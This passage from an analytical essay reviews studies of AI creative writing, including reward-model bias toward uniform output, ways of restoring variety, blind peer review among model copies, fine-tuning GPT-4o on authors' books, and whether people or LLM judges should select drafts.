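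Jiang and colleagues had 25 people assess each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality, and also when people disagreed about them. Some of the drop for answers of similar quality would happen with any judge, because correlations fall when there is less variation to explain. Even so, a reward model that gives different scores to two answers people like equally will train the writing model to produce one and stop producing the other, much as the bonus for typical text does.

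### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, recovers some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of how many independent ways the answers varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Much of the new variety may therefore be in the phrasing. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

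Jiang and colleagues found that a different way of sampling words left most of the similarity in place. They want developers to change the training as well, so that users get varied answers without having to ask for them. They didn't test such a change, so their experiments can't show how well it would work.

When several models criticise one another's work, revision can make their stories more alike. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a form of blind peer review. Three copies of a model, each playing a different kind of writer, drafted a science-fiction story of about 300 words. Each copy commented on the others' drafts, then revised its own without seeing the others' revisions. When the model was a small Llama, GPT-4o scored these stories at about 4 out of 5 on five qualities, compared with 3.4 to 3.6 for stories from a single copy and 3.7 to 3.9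 for stories from copies that read each other's revisions.

The advantage over open discussion is small, and it was measured by an LLM judge. Nine students also rated stories, but only those from the blind reviews, so their ratings can't show whether people preferred these to the stories from open discussion. Three of the other four measures compared the stories with classic science-fiction novels, and the fourth was based on how low a probability the model gave to the words it wrote. None compared the stories with each other, so they don't show whether blind review kept the three writers' work distinct. The experiment is better evidence that criticism and revision can raise a judge's score than that they preserve variety.

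### Good books in place of a judge

The best evidence against premise 4 comes from a study that used no judge at the writing stage. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. Writers and models wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

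In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the instructions alone. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the contents of each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They did this for 30 living authors and left the passages that the writers were imitating out of the training data.

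The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. No writer judged their own work. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the model's passage. The study reports odds ratios for the prompted models, which are converted to percentages here using the method that reproduces the study's published percentages for the fine-tuned models.

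| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA-trained | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning shifted trained readers from clearly disliking the machine's prose to mildly preferring it. They chose it for writing quality 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers disliked the passages that looked most like machine writing, partly because of their clichés, but general readers didn't mind those passages.

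Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage per author, and nothing scored it, compared it with other drafts or sent it back for revision. A network therefore doesn't need a separate judge during the writing to produce short passages that experts prefer to other experts' work. If Poincaré was right that the inventor never thinks of most sterile combinations, the fine-tuned model may resemble the inventor, because training had made it unlikely to produce bad sentences.

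But people had already done a great deal of judging. The authors had revised their books, editors had cut them, and prize juries had honoured many of the authors. The researchers then chose whose books to use. Good examples can replace an explicit judge because they reflect these earlier judgments. In Elton's terms, a system that relies on such examples is closer to the jazz player who formed his taste before performing than to Johnson-Laird's program, whose rules a person had to write out.

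The instructions had also specified what should happen in each passage, a decision that takes much of a novelist's judgement. In the editing study, Chakrabarty and colleagues had models write from prompts of about 30 words and of 150 to 200 words. A retrained version of their judge gave the models median scores of 4.8 to 6.6 on the short prompts, and gave the newest models around 7 on the long ones. MFA students scored 8.6. The gap between students and models proves little, because the researchers had trained this judge to score published work by MFA students at 7.5 and prize-winning prose at 10. The models' improvement with longer prompts is better evidence, and suggests that they need more help with what to write than with how to phrase it.

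The writers were also at a disadvantage because they had to imitate someone else's voice, and they may write better in their own. And 450 words is too short to show whether a model can tell that a chapter isn't working. A model also can't be fine-tuned on books in a style that nobody has written in yet, just as Monet's admirers had no earlier examples of his style to learn from.

### Who should make the short list

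In Oleinik's division of labour, the machine draws up the long list and people draw up the short list. To test this, researchers could have people and a model choose from the same drafts, then ask other readers to compare the two selections blind. The two studies of selection come close, but neither had people choose from the full set of drafts. In one, professional writers preferred the edits picked by the judge trained on editors' corrections over random edits. In the other, crowd-workers only slightly preferred the stories that Fein and colleagues' judge picked as best over those it picked as worst.

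How well a person chooses for others depends on how far their tastes agree. General readers in the comparison with MFA writers agreed little on the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.08. If they chose each option about equally often, two of them would have agreed on roughly 54% of pairs. A general reader choosing from 16 drafts for another general reader would then gain about 0.2 standard deviations by the arithmetic for drafts, no more than the average LLM judge. The MFA-trained readers had a kappa of 0.41, or about 70% agreement, which implies a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations when one chooses for a reader with the same training. These figures are rough because the pairs set people's work against a model's, and drafts by a single model may be harder to tell apart. They support having a person make the short list if that person shares the intended readers' taste, but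 offer little support for picking a person at random.

People don't necessarily use AI suggestions well. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants saw seven AI-generated ideas in each round before submitting their own. On a five-point scale, their submissions were on average nearly half a point less original than the AI's ideas, so they would have scored higher by copying those. They may not have recognized how good the suggestions were. They may also have wanted to think of something themselves, which is a reasonable aim that the scores don't measure.

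When people do use the suggestions, their work can become more alike. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In another experiment the survey covers, people who used the image generator Midjourney for inspiration often copied elements of its images, and their designs were less varied and original than those of people who used an image search or no aid. A person who only picks from a list of suggestions can't add variety that the list lacks.

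Adding more models to the panel doesn't help much either. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the six models' ratings each correlated with the human ratings at between 0.41 and 0.52. If their errors had been independent and their ratings equally spread, the average of all six would have correlated at nearly 0.8. It reached only 0.50, below the best single model, so the models must have made many of the same mistakes. Condorcet's argument for trusting a majority assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply to judges like these.

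Context also affects people's judgments more than models'. Lyu and colleagues had 1,195 people rate the creativity of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, either from a plain description or with added social, market or reputational information. The added information changed people's ratings significantly but left the models' largely unchanged. A publisher trying to predict what will succeed this season would probably want a judge that responds to this information, though an unknown novelist might prefer one that doesn't.
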